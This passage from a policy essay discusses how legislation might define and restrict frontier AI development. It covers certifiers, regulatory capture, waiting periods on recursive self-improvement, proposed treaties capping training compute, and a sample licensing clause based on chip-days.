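| The developer | Counting compute under SB 53 | It gains or loses by the answer |
| A panel for the contract | OpenAI and Microsoft, 2025 | It can only apply the definition it gets |
| A public agency | The European Commission | It may lack data and specialists |
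| Outside evaluators inside the company | METR at Anthropic | They depend on the company for access |
| International inspectors | Draft treaties on superintelligence | States have to let them in |

Access to the data doesn't guarantee agreement either, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress showed. A drafter can't remove that uncertainty, but can decide who has the burden of proof. A law could require an agency to prove that a company has crossed the threshold, or it could treat the threshold as crossed unless the company can rule that out. In Anthropic's case, those two rules would have given opposite results.

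In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would rely on a combination of certifiers. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release or an internal training run through a defined administrative process.

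Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap requires only reliable information about how many chips there are and what they are being used for, not a judgment about whether a model is safe.

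### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. Others outside the administration share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in the lead has an interest in a rule that keeps competitors in their current order, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

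Amodei has several replies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, which is why he wants outside testers. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small rivals wouldn't bear the cost of complying. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. A company trying to shape the law in its own favor would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both.

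These are good answers to the charge that the plan is a trick, but they protect less completely against capture that develops later. Evaluators who sit in a company's offices for years may want its goodwill, or a job there, and only a few organisations have the skills to do the work. A law could help by giving evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw, paying them from a public fund, and limiting what the company can redact. The political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, while Stanton expects more interest once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

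### What follows: a waiting period

Amodei's fourth principle comes closer than anything else in these texts to regulating recursive AI. Amodei accepts that self-improvement comes in degrees, starting with ordinary uses such as writing code to filter data, and doesn't try to define where it becomes dangerous. The law would instead make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

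This drafting is clever because nobody has to certify that a company has achieved recursive AI. The wait applies to one step in the loop, however much of the work people still do. But the wording introduces new terms to argue over. A developer might release ten slightly better models in a row and claim that none is "significantly" more capable than the last. If a model is trained continually, there is no clear date on which training ends and the wait begins. And research on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more capable, so an inspector would have to decide whether that research was allowed during the wait.

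Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), bars the use of each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" in research aimed at improving future models during that period. Häggström, a critic of the AI race, finds the wait hopelessly short. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from the dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 days to pressure from competitors and investors. The period in an order Trump signed in June also shrank. The order asks for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days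 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Two estimates suggest how much time a wait would buy. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at superintelligence, and Lifland at two earlier milestones:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
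|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his first pacing essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If each day of waiting beyond 60 added as much delay as each day between 14 and 60, a wait of about six months would delay superintelligence by one year. The estimates aren't independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. A developer who exploited the word "significantly" would lose less time than the table shows.

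Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A rule's effect therefore depends more on which activities it stops than on how long it stops them.

### Treaties and the means to slow down

A national rule does not restrict developers abroad. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

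The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* tries to prepare for such an agreement without specifying when it should apply. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it gives no one a duty to slow down. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a list of its signatories from July 28, which had 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, 267 of them anonymous. Leaving out a threshold avoids the risk of setting it in the wrong place, and the tools would be useful wherever governments later set it.

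In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. States would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient algorithms, because such work would gradually make the compute limit useless.

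The limit is a hundredth of the one in SB 53 and far below the compute used to train today's leading models. The draft is meant to stop development before there is evidence that a system is nearly superintelligent, so that nobody needs to know exactly where superintelligence begins. This gives a wide margin for error but prohibits many models that would have been harmless.

Anthropic has suggested a looser version. Scientific American reports that the company suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, and cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent. The comparison works better for chips than for AI models, because inspectors can count missiles and the machines in a data centre, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy to a disk. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that the proposal wasn't a genuine call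 to slow down.

### Revising the definition

A threshold that takes years to amend will be wrong for much of the time it is in force. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under Amodei's proposal, the statute would set an initial waiting period, which an agency could lengthen.

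If a threshold is easy to revise, a company or government can move it just when it becomes inconvenient. One solution is to let a regulator tighten a limit immediately but loosen it only after publishing the reasons and waiting for objections. Another is an expiry date, which forces the legislature to reconsider the definition even if nobody wants to.

### Turning a slogan into a clause

Suppose a legislator wants to enact the sentence "No one may build superintelligence." An inspector who walked into a data centre with only that sentence would have no idea what to look for. The offence would also be complete only once the machine existed, when it might be too late to do anything about it. The clause therefore has to prohibit an earlier step that leaves evidence. Here is one version, with illustrative numbers:

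1. Nobody may begin or continue training an AI model that will take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without a licence from the agency. The total includes the training of any earlier model from which the developer builds the new one.
2. For every run above a tenth of that limit, the developer must keep records of which chips worked on it and for how long, and let inspectors check them on site.
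3. If an inspector finds an unlicensed run above the limit, the developer must stop it within 24 hours and keep the model sealed until the agency decides what to do with it.
4. The agency must review the limit every six months. It may lower the limit at once, but may raise it only 90 days after publishing its reasons.

The inspector can now calculate whether the developer has passed the limit. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. If the records show all 30,000 working on one model for five months, the developer has passed the limit, regardless of how it describes the project.

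The clause no longer uses the word "superintelligence", and it loses some of that word's meaning. A very large weather-prediction model would need a licence even though it couldn't write a letter. A developer with a much better algorithm might build something superintelligent with 10<sup>25</sup> operations without breaking any rule. The clause also doesn't cover what people do with a model after training. The roughly 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were copies of a trained model, and running more copies adds nothing to the total in clause 1.

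The hardest question now arises when the agency decides which large runs to license, and the original sentence contains no guidance beyond "not superintelligence". The agency could require a developer to show that the previous model stays below expert teams in most of a published list of fields, and that the new run is unlikely to change this. The second claim would be a forecast, which the developer would be better placed to make than the agency.

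The legislator could recover part of the original meaning by adding a fifth clause that lets the agency suspend any system that outperforms expert teams across most of the same list, however little compute the system took. This would cover the efficient algorithm and the large group of copies, as long as somebody tested them. It would also bring back disputes about which fields to include, which experts to use and how to mark the work. A developer could challenge a suspension in court on any of those grounds, so the agency would need the power to keep the system switched off during the case.
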